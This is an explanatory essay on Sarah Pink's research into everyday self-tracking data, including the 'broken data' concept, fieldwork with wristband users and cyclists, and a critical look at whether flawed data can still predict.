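# Sarah Pink on data anxieties, broken data and everyday trust in digital systems

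## Who is Sarah Pink, and how does she study life with data?

Sarah Pink is a British anthropologist and documentary filmmaker at Monash University in Melbourne. She studies how people live with digital data and automated technologies. Since the mid-2010s, she and various co-authors have written about the data people encounter in everyday life, such as a step count on a phone or a graph of last night's sleep. They argue that this data is usually incomplete and that people repair it and adapt it to their own purposes. They also argue that trust in a technology develops from everyday circumstances, so engineers cannot build it into a product.

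Most of their evidence comes from ethnography, in which researchers learn how people live by spending time with them, watching what they do and asking them to show and explain it. Much of this evidence concerns self-tracking, or recording one's own steps, sleep, food or exercise with an app or a worn device. In this work, "personal data" mainly means these records.

### From bullfights to self-driving cars

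Pink trained in visual anthropology, which uses photography and film as research methods. She took a master's degree in it at Manchester in 1990 and a doctorate in social anthropology at Kent in 1996, according to *Sarah Pink*, a profile by the research project How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? In *Meet the Author*, an interview for the publisher Taylor & Francis, she calls the Manchester degree the most important single influence on her career. Her doctoral research was about women and bullfighting in Spain. In Pink and Burgos (2017), a published conversation with the media scholar Hugo Burgos, she recalls that few fans filmed the fights but photography was central to the culture, so she learned to photograph them. She had to learn to anticipate each step of the performance to avoid pressing the shutter too late.

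Pink took up video when she did commercial research for the research arm of Unilever, the household goods company, on how people in England clean their homes and do their laundry. She developed two techniques that she still uses: the video tour, in which people lead her around a home or a town while she films, and the video re-enactment, in which they perform a routine for the camera. From about 2005 she studied towns in the Slow City movement, which promotes a calmer way of life, and from about 2010 she worked with designers. Both projects drew her towards the future as a subject, she says in FARSIGHT's *The Future is Mundane*, because a town that joins such a movement and a designer who sketches a product are both working towards a world that does not exist yet.

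Pink was a professor of social sciences at Loughborough from 2008, moved to RMIT University in Melbourne in 2012, and directed its Digital Ethnography Research Centre from 2015 to 2017. A visiting professorship at Halmstad University in 2016 and 2017 connected her with the Swedish colleagues who appear throughout this work. In 2018 she founded the Emerging Technologies Research Lab at Monash, which spans a computing department and a design department, according to Monash University's *Professor Sarah Pink*. By then her research included self-driving cars. Monash University's *Will my self driving car kill me?*, the summary of a 2018 keynote, says that both utopian and dystopian forecasts about such cars leave out how and why people use technology.

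The works that matter most here run as follows.

- In 2016, Pink, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Data Ethnographies 5*, a working paper with ten authors, first proposed thinking of data as "broken".
- In 2017, Pink, Sumartojo and colleagues (2017), in *Mundane data*, wrote about cyclists who track their commutes. Shanti Sumartojo did fieldwork for the cycling study; the other authors are the sociologist Deborah Lupton and Christine Heyes LaBond.
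- In January 2018, Pink, Lanzeni and Horst (2018), in *Data anxieties*, took up the worries that come with having data in everyday life. Debora Lanzeni and Heather Horst are both anthropologists.
- Also in 2018, Pink, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Broken data*, turned the working paper into a journal article. Minna Ruckenstein is an anthropologist in Helsinki, Robert Willim an ethnologist and artist at Lund, and Melisa Duque a design researcher.
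- In 2020, Fors, Pink and colleagues (2020), in *Imagining Personal Data*, gathered four years of research on self-tracking into a book. Vaike Fors comes from pedagogy, the study of how people learn, Martin Berg from sociology, and Tom O'Dell from ethnology, the Nordic study of everyday culture.
- In the same year Pink published an article on trust and sharing in self-driving cars with Osz, Raats, Lindgren and Fors, and in 2025 came her book *Can We Trust Technology?*

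"Pink's argument" is therefore shorthand for research that several people divided between them. For the *Broken data* article, Pink and Fors worked with self-trackers, Ruckenstein with a Finnish social media archive and Willim with digital sound. For the book, Pink and Fors again met users, Berg interviewed designers and read their sales material, and O'Dell went to a seventeenth-century Swedish castle to study how people learned to look at themselves in mirrors. The research on how ordinary people handle their step counts is mainly by Pink, Fors and Sumartojo.

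### The view they opposed

In *Broken Data*, a short newsletter piece that shares its title with the article, Pink (2019) most plainly describes the two hopes the group was arguing against. The first was that analysts could find patterns in the past records held in big data, the very large datasets that companies and public bodies accumulate, and predict how certain people were likely to behave. The second was that people with unhealthy habits would change them after seeing personal data from a wearable device, such as their steps, heart rate and calories.

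Berg encountered the second hope in February 2015, when he bought a Jawbone UP, a wristband that logged movement and sleep. The marketing promised "a better version of you". After he typed in his age, weight and height, the app told him to lose weight, walk at least 10,000 steps a day and sleep eight hours a night. Such products are based on the theory that people who are shown the gap between their measured behaviour and a target will close it. Researchers in human–computer interaction had built this theory into many devices because they believed that self-monitoring works.

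Pink argues that both hopes seem to need accurate and complete data, because nobody should predict a crime or adjust a diet from a faulty record. She was worried about what governments and companies would do on this assumption. In January 2017 she told Burgos that predictive analysis and "data driven policy" were among the things that had preoccupied her and her colleagues the year before, and that the prospect was "terrifying" for an anthropologist. The group had started a Data Ethnographies Lab at RMIT in response. It put its first position paper straight online because a journal might have taken two years, which she thought would be too late.

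These writings criticise a general view and name few people who defend it. The *Broken data* article also concedes that data analysts already make some allowance for noisy data. Forecasters don't need perfect data, and an insurer with patchy data on a million drivers can still price policies better than one with none. Evidence that data is incomplete is therefore a strong objection to treating it as a faithful copy of life, but a much weaker one to using it to improve on a guess.

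Scholars in critical data studies, a field that examines who makes data, how, and in whose interest, had already spent years objecting to the idea that data are pure and objective. Fors and colleagues quote the geographer Rob Kitchin, for whom data are "inherently partial, selective and representative", and Geoffrey Bowker, who called "raw data" both an oxymoron and a bad idea. José van Dijck used "dataism" to describe the widespread belief that people can objectively quantify all kinds of human behaviour. Other criticisms were political. Elizabeth Shove argued that behaviour-change programmes put the burden of responsibility on individuals, and Christopher Till described self-tracking as free labour, since a jogger's data have commercial value to somebody else. In 2012, danah boyd and Kate Crawford warned that limited access to big data creates new divides between those who have it and those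 who do not. In *Living with Data*, Kennedy (2018) places this concern among wider worries about algorithms and inequality.

Kennedy wanted data studies to pay more attention to everyday experience, and Pink's group thought it could contribute to this. Fors and colleagues accept most of the political critique but object to stopping there, because an account only about discipline and surveillance treats the person wearing the device as passive. The questions of what wearers do with the numbers and how it feels to have them remained largely open.

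### Four working ideas

Design anthropology studies how people design and use things, and looks towards possible futures. Unlike most anthropology, which describes, it also tries to influence those futures. In November 2017, for example, the book's authors held a workshop at Halmstad where they asked designers, developers and researchers to think of health trackers as tools for learning instead of tools for changing behaviour. Two guests from the Quantified Self, an international community of committed self-trackers, showed a prototype with a single button. The wearer presses it when they notice a sensation they have chosen to track, and the device stores the time. One of the guests, Tomas Blomseth Christiansen, had spent five years recording every sneeze to try to cure his allergies.

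Emergence is the view that people, technologies and surroundings are always taking shape together, so futures are uncertain. Pink's use of her own iPhone is an example. It had counted her steps in the background for a long time, but she hardly looked at the count. When she spent two months in Denmark in 2018, she began checking it to make sense of how she was moving around an unfamiliar city. Once she was back in Melbourne, she soon forgot about it again. Although the app stayed the same, what she used it for depended on where she was, and nobody could have worked that out from its specification.

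Fors and colleagues openly present emergence as a theoretical position rather than a change they have observed in the world. Fieldwork can illustrate such a position and show that it is useful, but it can't really confirm it. So when they conclude that the future is uncertain and that predictive claims deserve suspicion, they are partly restating the assumption they began with.

Improvisation, in this work, means the small, unplanned adjustments people make so that a technology serves their own purposes. The idea comes from the anthropologists Tim Ingold and Elizabeth Hallam. In *Creativity and Cultural Improvisation* (2007), they write that "there is no script for social and cultural life", so people have to work it out as they go along. They describe improvisation as generative (culture comes out of it), as responsive to what other people are doing, and as something that takes time. They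 also insist that it is a normal part of everyday life, not a talent peculiar to artists.

Jens, who showed Fors his tracking habits over Skype, often had to walk another hundred steps before bed to reach the target in his app. He fitted this into family life by finding a spot in the house where he could walk without disturbing the others, but he also said that the phone had "enslaved" him. Pink's group contrasts this kind of adaptation with what it calls the innovation narrative, in which a company finishes a product and the product then affects society.

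Digital materiality is the view that digital and physical things are parts of the same processes, so researchers can't study one properly without the other. An Australian participant who worked in IT wore his Fitbit on a clip, in a pocket or on his belt. He told Pink that colleagues with the wristband version could register a step by moving an arm, whereas his device counted only when his whole body moved. He trusted his number more for that reason. Both devices displayed "steps", but each count depended on the device, where it was worn and how the wearer moved.

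### Filming a routine that is not happening

In one re-enactment, a participant called Josefine showed Fors how she used her running app. She pretended to lie on her sofa watching television, and when the imaginary commercials came on, she picked up her iPad and scrolled through social media, news and tracking apps as she would on any evening. Fors would not have learned about this habit by asking how often Josefine checked her data, because it was too ordinary to mention.

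Critics could object that people behave differently for a camera, but Pink told Burgos that she is "not trying to observe what happens". She argues that people never do a routine the same way twice, so even a year of daily watching would not reveal what they *usually* do. The participant knows that best. By performing the routine, they produce an abstraction of it and bring up details they know from practice but have never put into words. This is a good defence of the method as a way to study habit and meaning. But if Josefine in fact opened the app twice a month, a re-enactment would not reveal that, and a researcher would need something like a log from her iPad.

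The rest of the fieldwork was also brief and concentrated. Pink and Fors met people in cafés, at home, at their universities or online. They asked how each person had started tracking and how the device fitted into daily life, then asked about possible futures, such as a health insurer using the data. Cyclists wore helmet cameras and later talked through the footage with a researcher. Pink knows that anthropologists who regard long fieldwork as the core of the discipline criticise this approach, and she told Burgos that perhaps what she does "is not strictly anthropology". The meetings also changed the tracking habits that Pink and Fors were studying. One man bought a wireless scale shortly afterwards, and another participant, uneasy after the talk about surveillance, stopped tracking altogether.

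More recently, she has adapted the technique to explore the future. In a "pre-enactment", participants receive a few projections for 2050, such as the number of days above 40 degrees, and act out a possible routine in their own homes. They might dry the laundry against a hot window.

The researchers also studied their own experience, a method called autoethnography. In 2015 the book's four authors wore Jawbone wristbands for about three months and shared their sleep and exercise data between Sweden and Australia. They wanted to know how it feels to have such data and to let friends read it, so that they could recognise the feeling when participants described it. This was sensible preparation for interviewing, but they also say that the book's themes, including improvisation, began to develop during the experiment. They therefore met their participants with some idea of what they would find,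 and that idea came partly from the experience of four academics who studied everyday life for a living.

### What eighteen people can and cannot show

The self-tracking part of *Broken data* draws on eighteen participants in Australia and Sweden and tells the story of one of them at length. One well-described case can be enough to prove that something happens. It can also show, step by step, how a person came to adopt an odd practice and why it seems reasonable to them.

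Re-enactments cannot show how common a practice is. In the article, Pink and colleagues report that "many participants" handled their data in similarly idiosyncratic ways, but they give no count, and a count out of eighteen would reveal little about the millions of people who own such devices. They also cite a 2013 market survey, according to which a third of Americans who had owned an activity tracker stopped using it within six months. Re-enactments could not have produced that figure, which gives no information about what it was like to stop. Pink and colleagues acknowledge such limits, writing that research on broken data has to rest on relatively small, in-depth studies, that surveys might accompany it, and that questions about power and regulation also need other kinds of analysis.

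Cause is even harder to establish through interviews and self-observation, because they have no comparison group. Fors and colleagues state flatly that new technologies and new ways of displaying data do not change people's behaviour, and they treat this as something most anthropologists and sociologists already know. They report that their own wristbands rarely made the four of them exercise more. But if a tracker led people to walk an extra three hundred steps a day on average, with some doing far more and most doing nothing different, eighteen interviews would probably turn up a few enthusiasts and many people who noticed no difference. Detecting the average effect would take a trial that gave trackers to some people at random and withheld them from others.

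## What is broken data, and what do its three cases show?

Broken data is a way of thinking about data as incomplete, damaged and repaired, always relative to what someone wants from it. Suppose a woman's step count is missing a week. The record is broken for a doctor who wants to know how far she walked that week, but it may be good enough for the woman, who only wants to see whether she walks more than she did last year.

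The idea of broken data dates from a workshop in Copenhagen on 29 August 2016. The organisers had asked Willim to film the event, and when he tested his iPhone with an external microphone a couple of weeks beforehand, the recordings had sharp digital cracks in them. Willim (2016), in *The Noise at The End of The Data Stream*, used these spoilt files to ask what makes data broken. In the working paper that followed, Pink and colleagues asked who finds data broken and where, how people repair it, and why anyone might need a research agenda on the subject. Four of the paper's ten authors took up these questions in the 2018 article through three cases.

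### Shipbreakers and data scientists

The word "broken" came from Steven Jackson, a scholar of technology whose *Rethinking Repair* (2014) proposed "broken world thinking". This approach starts from erosion, breakdown and decay, whereas most writing about technology starts from novelty and progress. His main example is the beaches of Bangladesh, where workers with little more than blowtorches take apart an ocean freighter in weeks. He cites estimates that 80 per cent of the world's commercial fleets end up there or in neighbouring India. Most people have seen pictures of ships being launched but hardly any of ships being taken apart. Jackson also argues that innovation depends on repair. The early internet grew as people ran into the limits of existing protocols and worked around them, and some of its most admired features came about almost by accident.

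Tanweer, Fiore-Gartland and Aragon (2016), in *Impediment to insight to innovation*, applied this thinking to data science. Two ethnographers spent about 50 hours watching six university researchers and their four mentors work with large data sets. One economist, Louis, loaded one per cent of his data and filled 60 gigabytes of memory, because his software was storing every zero as a value. An astronomer, Sam, estimated that his project would take 100 years. Both had to learn more about how their data was organised before they could go on. Tanweer and colleagues conclude that such repairs produce knowledge, and that the graduate students and postdoctoral fellows who tend to do this work get little credit.

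Pink and her co-authors kept the idea that breakdown is ordinary and extended it beyond the laboratory. They argue that people also repair data at home, and that data about a body changes as the body and its routines change.

### Why a metaphor?

Pink and her co-authors call broken data a concept-metaphor, the anthropologist Henrietta Moore's term for a deliberately partial idea that opens up questions. Ruckenstein's follow-up paper, *Broken data and unexpected research questions*, explains that such terms get their meaning in practice, from one context to the next. Broken data is therefore "not an objective state", as Pink and her co-authors put it. Inspecting a file isn't enough to tell whether its data is broken, because that also depends on who wants to use it and for what. A statistician may have to know about every anomaly in a data set, while another researcher can ignore the same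 anomalies and a third can study them. The metaphor is meant to keep these differences in view without settling them.

A metaphor can be more or less useful, but it can't be false. Pink and her co-authors, however, also draw a factual conclusion from theirs, about whether data can predict anything. If data is only ever broken for some purpose, they have to show that it is broken for prediction, and evidence that it fails at something else isn't enough. Whether data is broken for a given purpose is still a matter of fact. If a doctor wants step counts for every day of last week, a record with Tuesday missing is broken for that purpose.

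### David's wristband

One of the first things David, one of the eighteen self-trackers, showed Pink was the broken wristband he was still wearing. Part of it had dropped off without his noticing. For about a week he could get it going by poking it, but it stopped three days before they met. He did not believe in the app's suggested remedies, and other people had told him that the bands only last a year. He decided that buying a new band would mend his data.

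While the band still worked, he had been annoyed that it didn't detect his cycling. He could enter a ride in the app by hand, but this didn't add to his step count. So he put the band in his jeans pocket, where it counted his leg movements as steps, though not many. He knew he was cycling, he told Pink, but "I still want it to know". He could also log his swims, but he got no reward for them and stopped.

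Pink asked how useful such data could be to the company. David replied that he didn't care and felt no responsibility to give it accurate data. He added that if everybody used the band as he did, the company's data "might just be completely compromised".

Pink treats the pocket trick as a repair because it filled a gap in a record that David wanted to be coherent for himself. But the trick also recorded pedal strokes as footsteps, which damages the data for an analyst who assumes that every recorded step is a footstep. The metaphor of broken data should lead a researcher to notice that whether a change repairs the data depends on who is using it. David's last remark is weaker evidence because it is a guess about many strangers.

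### A gap and a spike on a Finnish forum

Ruckenstein's case concerns professional analysts working with data from Suomi24 ("Finland24"), a Finnish discussion forum. Its owner, the media company Aller, gave researchers access to tens of millions of messages spanning 15 years. The Language Bank of Finland, which keeps text collections for academics, hosted the archive and offered a tool for searching words within single sentences, which suited linguists. But Ruckenstein's group, Citizen Mindscapes, wanted to follow topics and moods as they rose and fell across the forum, so its members spent two years cleaning and repairing the same archive.

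When the researchers plotted the number of messages over time, they saw a gap in 2004–2005 and a spike in July 2009. Nobody at the company could explain the gap. The researchers first suspected that a dramatic event had caused the spike, but employees remembered a spam bot, a program that posts unwanted messages automatically.

Ruckenstein later gave more detail on both the gap and the spike. The gap was probably a technical error in retrieving messages from the database. The spike became puzzling again when one of the company's moderators objected that programmers had already cleaned the data, so it should not contain that much spam. In January 2018 the group began to look more closely. The archive held 32,033 messages for 17 July 2009, and 17,850 of them contained the same notice that an administrator had removed the message. A bot had caused the spike after all, but more than half of that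 day's messages were traces of the clean-up. Anyone counting words in the archive would therefore count the administrators' notices along with what Finns had written.

To control such surprises, the group was setting up a database with a "frozen" version of the archive that no longer grows. The frozen version still contains errors, but they are the same for everyone who uses it.

Pink and her co-authors also call the forum data broken because it gives a partial and exaggerated picture of Finnish society. This stretches the word a long way. A missing year is a fault in the archive, and somebody might still recover the messages. But even a complete archive would over-represent people who like to write on forums. To account for that, researchers would need to know who the writers were and compare them with the population.

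### When the noise is the music

Willim's phone stored the cracks in his test recordings the same way it would store a voice, and a loudspeaker turns both into sound. Listeners call the cracks noise because they wanted to hear something else. Willim writes that sound engineers have no general rule for how much noise to remove and decide by taste, convention and how they imagine the finished piece.

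In the 1990s the musicians Oval, Pole and Ryoji Ikeda deliberately made music from skipping compact discs, broken circuits and corrupted data streams. By 2010 film-makers could buy Data Glitch, a plug-in that let them corrupt their images "with ease". The researcher Rosa Menkman reported that many artists objected to calling an effect produced on demand a glitch, because they considered it a filter with a preset.

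For *I am sitting in a room* (1969), the composer Alvin Lucier recorded himself speaking, played the recording back into the room, recorded the result and kept repeating this. Each pass strengthened the frequencies at which the room resonates, until the words could no longer be understood and perhaps only their rhythm remained. In the text he reads aloud, Lucier describes the process and presents it as a way to smooth out irregularities in his speech. Willim finds no point in the piece at which the data obviously breaks.

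Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that noise depends on purpose, because an artist is free to choose the purpose. That freedom also makes the case a poor guide to forecasting. Although a composer can decide to like a distorted voice, a hospital that plans from distorted records will have the wrong number of beds.

### Can broken data still predict?

Pink and her co-authors conclude from these cases that "we cannot therefore regard data as having objectively reliable predictive qualities". Whether this follows depends on the kind of error in the data.

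Suppose each user's daily step count is typically off by 2,000, with errors that are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. Most of these random errors cancel out in an average. With 10,000 users, the average is typically off by 2,000 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 20 steps. Now suppose one user in five leaves out an activity equivalent to 2,000 steps, as David left out his swims. The average is then too low by a fifth of 2,000, or 400 steps. Adding more users does not reduce this systematic error.

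| Users (illustrative) | Typical error in the average from random mistakes | Error in the average from the omitted activity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 steps | 400 steps |
| 10,000 | 20 steps | 400 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 2 steps | 400 steps |

Most of the errors the article describes are systematic. David's unlogged swims always make him look less active than he is, and his pocketed rides make up only part of the shortfall. His dead wristband could cause either random or systematic error. If bands fail at random, the gaps hardly affect an average, but if people who have stopped exercising are slower to replace them, data from the remaining users will overstate average activity. On Suomi24, the gap would appear as a false slump in a chart of the forum's growth, and the bot's activity as a false boom. Messages from other years cannot correct either error. Lucier's room also distorts sound systematically,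 because it reinforces the same frequencies each time the recording is replayed. Averaging many recordings would reduce random hiss, but each replay strengthens the resonance.

This gives the authors a better argument than their own. The main attraction of big data is its volume, which does not cure systematic error. But analysts can sometimes find and correct such an error. Rachel, an oceanographer in the study by Tanweer and colleagues, was combining measurements from dozens of research cruises when her results suddenly jumped. She sorted through the cruises, found one whose readings differed drastically from the rest, and tracked down a researcher who had helped collect them. Someone had changed the instrument's sensitivity. Rachel calibrated the readings to match the others, then worked with the instrument staff so that the system would record any future change automatically.

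Even an uncorrected error can be harmless if it stays constant. If a fifth of users always leave out 2,000 steps, the average is always 400 too low, and a forecast that people will walk 300 more steps next year can still be right. The forecast goes wrong if the omission changes, for instance if users begin to log their swims because an update rewards swimming. Comparisons between a town with a pool and a town without one will also mislead. An insurer pricing David's own policy cannot rely on 10,000 other people's errors to cancel out his.

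None of the three cases includes a forecast. Testing whether data predicts reliably means making predictions from it and comparing them with what happens, and the answer will differ from one use to another. Pink and her co-authors may only mean that no data set is reliable in itself, apart from a use and a setting. That is true but a much milder claim. In her 2019 newsletter piece, Pink wrote that digital data "should not be treated as providing certainties", which few statisticians would dispute. Ruckenstein concedes that researchers already know their data is imperfect. Her more useful point is that people who reuse other people's data may not know beforehand *how* it is imperfect.

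### What other researchers have done with the idea

The article by Pink and her co-authors has 125 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Dourish and Gómez Cruz made early use of it in *Datafication and data fiction* (2018), where they argue that data only becomes meaningful when people fit it into a story. They describe a Californian trial of GPS trackers on paroled sex offenders. A parole officer could have a man's coordinates and still not know whether he was in a hardware store or the bar next door, so officers had to visit the places on the map. Parolees could point to the same record as an alibi when the police suspected them. The record was inadequate for one purpose but reliable enough for another, which supports the metaphor of broken data and counts against a general distrust of data. Dourish and Gómez Cruz also point out that anyone who combines records assumes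 they are similar enough, an assumption that David's pedal strokes would violate.

In *Maintaining and Repairing the Cancer Registries' Regime of Knowing* (2025), Lambotte and Martin-Scholz add the analysis of power that Pink and her colleagues said in 2018 their concept would need. They do so through the kind of small, deep study that Pink and her colleagues had recommended, looking at two French registries that try to record every cancer case in their area. The staff cannot use social security numbers to link files, so they match patients by name, date of birth and address, any of which may be wrong. If a woman who had breast cancer in 1990 reappears with breast cancer in 2017, the staff compare the tumour types under international rules to decide whether this is a recurrence or a new case. Whether data are broken here depends on what they are used for, but the staff share a standard for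 judging this, which lets them compare cancer rates across years and countries.

Registry staff could often repair a record only if others let them see it. After health insurers imposed savings on medical laboratories in 2020, the laboratories cut off access to their data in a "soft strike", and registry staff had to find the reports in hospital binders and scan them. When a new national Health Data Hub asked for data, the registries sent it a restricted set and kept the more precise records, partly to protect their own authority. Some repairs were also dishonest. One epidemiologist complained that an outside researcher who had no figure for the share of French diagnoses confirmed by a laboratory had simply put in 89 per cent.

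Ruckenstein, who co-wrote the original paper, has since turned against its hopeful view of repair. In *The Darker Qualities of Repair* (2025), she examined what happened after Finnish health services introduced a data platform called Apotti. From discussions with doctors, she identified "corrective clicks", "workflow fixes" and "cosmetic repair", all of which can hide the underlying trouble or leave it in place. Unlike David, who chose to adjust his data, the doctors had to keep correcting a system that their employers had brought in to improve care, and the work distracted them from their patients.

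*Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala's introduction to the same journal issue, raises a problem for broken world thinking as a whole. Software companies release unfinished products and keep fixing them, so a researcher can truthfully describe almost any digital system as always falling apart. That description does not distinguish a harmless bug from a failure that wrecks someone's welfare claim. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala want researchers to specify what broke, who had the power to call it broken, and who bears the burden of repairing it.

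## Why do people keep using data they know to be inaccurate?

Fors and colleagues' main answer, in their 2020 book, is that inaccurate data can still be good enough to bring back the memory of a run or narrow down a guess. They also describe people who kept tracking mainly out of habit, and others, including the four authors themselves, who stopped for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

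### Four wristbands

Pink was already using a phone app called Moves when she put on her Jawbone wristband in 2015, and for most of the experiment she ran both. They gave her different step counts for the same day. This didn't bother her much, because until then she had judged her exercise by roughly how far she walked to work. She wanted an estimate she could compare with the previous day's, and she was elated to find that she seemed to move far more than she had imagined. She felt reassured that she was already doing enough, and did not exercise more as a result.

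Fors rides horses and has a bad back. She hoped the band would motivate her to train regularly at the gym, which bores her and which she never keeps up for more than two months. Instead she became interested in the sleep graph. At first she opened it each morning for fun, to see how the other three had slept, and later she compared it with how her back felt and whether she had a headache. After a few weeks she tired of this too, because she learned nothing she could use.

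O'Dell, who trains every day and has black belts in three martial arts, had the most to complain about. The app showed little deep sleep on mornings when he felt rested, and showed that he had slept very well when he was exhausted. It gave him the same average time however fast he ran. The distance it recorded for the same route varied by up to half a kilometre, or 5 per cent of his usual ten. Even comparing one day with another, as Pink did, would have worked for him only if the difference was large. He kept looking at the graphs anyway, and comparing himself with his colleagues.

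Berg had planned to follow the app's advice slavishly. One week he missed his target of 13,671 steps a day, which was an average of two days that included a long weekend walk. Another evening the app prompted him to go to bed at 9.57 the following night to prepare for "a brainy day". Once, at 9,700 steps, he paced around his flat almost naked after a shower to reach 10,000, and wondered whether the last 300 made any difference.

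All four gave up the Jawbone after some months. Pink found its demands unrealistic for her schedule and not very interesting. Fors lost the cap that covered the charging plug, so the band kept catching on her clothes. When she lost the charger too, she put the band in a drawer. O'Dell broke his by wearing it into a warm bath after a run. He never thought of replacing it because he trusted his bathroom mirror and his own body more than the app. Of these stories, only his has much to do with inaccuracy. Users who wanted to continue could not do so for long, because Jawbone liquidated its assets in 2017 and disabled the app the next year.

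Fors then took up another sleep app. By 10 December 2018 she had used it for 463 days in a row, although she didn't really need it and was no longer particularly interested. It had become part of going to bed and getting up. Fors and colleagues ask how tracking becomes meaningful enough for people to continue, but her streak suggests that it doesn't have to mean much to them. People may keep using an app that takes no effort and sits next to the alarm clock for longer than a more accurate device with a charger they can lose.

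### The self-improvement hypothesis

According to the theory behind products like the Jawbone, people have to gain an insight into themselves from their data before they change their behaviour. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *Personal Informatics, Self-Insight, and Behavior Change*, call this the self-improvement hypothesis. It dominates personal informatics, the study of systems for collecting data about oneself. In a well-known model by Li, Dey and Forlizzi, the user prepares, collects data, integrates it, reflects on it and acts. A later model, by Epstein and others, also allows for people switching or dropping devices because they have changed phones or the device has broken. Fors and colleagues object that both models still treat learning as something that happens in the head. Their participant Jens, a computer scientist who works on movement sensors, drew this idea on a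 whiteboard for Fors. He drew the human being as a brain and an arm, with a loop running from the device on the arm to the app and on to the brain.

Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues kept only 24 studies from a corpus of 6,568. Each study had to report insights that people had drawn from their data and could act on, and the system had to work without extra help such as coaching. Fors and colleagues report that the review found no direct evidence that the model fully matches how people use their devices. With so few studies, this is more a gap in the evidence than a refutation. The result also concerns only change that comes through insight. A tracker might instead get people to walk by sending reminders or encouraging rivalry with friends, so the review does not show that trackers leave behaviour unchanged.

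Ann-Christine, a Swedish participant, shows how the sequence can stall. Her step count showed that she walked very little, which she had known before she had the device. She told Fors that she asked herself what to do about it, didn't know, and got no further. The app's notifications did not move her, and she added that her calendar has no impact on her either.

Other participants did change their behaviour. Magnus, who was fifty, overweight and diabetic, lost weight when he first wore a wristband. The loss was temporary, which he blamed mostly on his medication, but three years later he would still go out again to reach 10,000 when his count was close. Berg ran more often and made detours to keep his count up. These cases don't fit the unqualified claim by Fors and colleagues that new technologies do not change people's behaviour. They are consistent with a narrower version of it, that a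 designer cannot count on the same number affecting everyone in the same way.

Jawbone was much more confident, stating that its coaching system got people to bed 23 minutes earlier on average and had them moving 27 per cent more during the day. Without a comparison group, these figures mean little, since people who have just bought a wristband have probably resolved to move more anyway. Kelvin Kwong, the company's head of behaviour change, also wrote that for every 30 minutes he stayed up past his usual bedtime, he tended to be 8 per cent less active the next day. An earlier night might have helped, but something else, such as a party, could have caused both the late night and the inactivity.

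### Learning with data instead of from it

Fors and colleagues argue that people learn *with* personal data rather than *from* it. People use the data alongside their memory, their surroundings and what they feel in their bodies while they get on with something else, rather than reading a fact about themselves off a screen and acting on it. This argument draws on theories of learning in which knowledge is a skill that people build up by taking part in an activity. Fors and colleagues make four claims about personal data: it is part of what people already know from practice without putting it into words; it keeps emerging as they move; it belongs to the surroundings in which they produce it; and they feel it as well as understand it.

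Magnus used his data in this way on the golf course. By the time he met O'Dell, he wore two wristbands. He had bought the second, a Garmin, because he feared the first was about to fail. The Garmin counted his steps less accurately, so he relied on the old band for steps and called the Garmin his "golf band". It showed him the distance to the green, and over many rounds he had learned how far he could hit with each club.

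He also knew how wrong the Garmin could be. He said its satellite positioning was off by 4 to 5 metres either way, so a reading of 135 metres might mean 131 or 139. That eight-metre difference is "a club", meaning it would change which club he should pick. So he checked the reading against his own eye, which he had relied on before.

A little arithmetic shows why this is sensible. Suppose the Garmin is typically off by 4.5 metres and Magnus's eye by 10 (an invented figure), and that the two errors are independent. If he gives each estimate a weight in proportion to one divided by the square of its error, the typical error of the combined estimate is

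1 / √(1/4.5² + 1/10²) ≈ 4.1 metres.

Using the faulty device along with his eye cuts his error by more than half compared with using his eye alone, but by only about 0.4 metres compared with using the device alone. On these numbers, he has good reason to keep using data he knows to be inaccurate, and somewhat less reason to trust his own judgement of distance than Fors and colleagues imply. His eye would matter more for judging things that a distance measurement doesn't include, such as the wind.

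Magnus told O'Dell that he had learned "a lot more about distance" than his clubs alone could teach him, which fits poorly with the claim that data is part of what people already know. Pink's elation at her step count fits poorly too, because she can hardly have already known something that surprised her so much. The claim does fit Ann-Christine, and it fits Richard, a media professional who showed Fors an app that had recorded his walks. He read out that he had burned 447 calories over 6.5 kilometres and said it did not mean much. Then he stopped at the map and remembered going round and round the same block looking for interesting houses. The map mattered to him because he had been there, while the calorie count was new information that he didn't care about.

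### Eighteen cyclists

The claim that data keeps emerging comes mainly from a study of people who tracked their cycle commutes in Melbourne and Canberra. In 2016 Pink and Sumartojo interviewed eighteen of them about their helmet-camera footage. They are a different group from the eighteen self-trackers in the article on broken data. In *Mundane data*, Pink and colleagues used the study to argue that big data cannot be understood without understanding the routines and improvisations of the people who produce it.

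These riders interpreted a speed in light of the weather, the season, the bike, how their legs felt and whether the device was working that day. They also compared it with their own earlier rides and those of strangers in online communities, so "fast" came to mean fast relative to somebody's data. One rider, Mark, recorded his speed, distance, elevation and heart rate. He said that ten years earlier he would have ridden up a hill and thought "Gee I'm fast", but now he could see how fast he really was, and this made him try harder. When the interviewer asked whether he would feel as fit without the data, he said he would still feel good, but less confident about that and about how he would do in a race.

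Fors and colleagues describe this as a dialogue in which the data confirms what Mark might have known from how tired he was, but in his own account the data also corrected him. He doesn't treat it as inaccurate, so he is an example of somebody who has stopped relying on his own impression rather than somebody who puts up with bad data. O'Dell, by contrast, believed his body over his sleep scores. Either of them could have been wrong. Nobody in these studies checked the devices against a more reliable instrument or followed anyone's health, so the interviews show whom or what people believed, but not whether they were right to. A measured track would have settled how long O'Dell's run was.

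The choice of participants also matters. People who track their commute every day have already found a use for the data, so it isn't surprising that they considered it important. The everyday self-trackers in the book were broadly middle-class people in Melbourne, Halmstad and Stockholm, mostly in professional jobs.

Fotopoulou, in *Understanding citizen data practices from a feminist perspective*, objects instead that even the cycling study focuses on data when it should focus on practices, meaning what people do, with which materials and skills, and what they take it to mean. The wording of the book's four claims partly supports her, since data is the subject of each. She argues that studying practices would bring back the human labour and the inequalities of race, class, gender and ability that are easy to miss in a seemingly ordinary routine. In Mark's case, a researcher might ask who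 can afford a bike computer and a heart-rate sensor, who has taught themselves to read the results, and who feels unwelcome in the online rankings.

Fors and colleagues agree that studying shared practices is useful. They didn't do this because they wanted to go beyond shared patterns to what individuals improvise and feel, which can differ greatly between two people with the same device. As a result, they say much more about Mark's confidence than about who is missing from his rankings.

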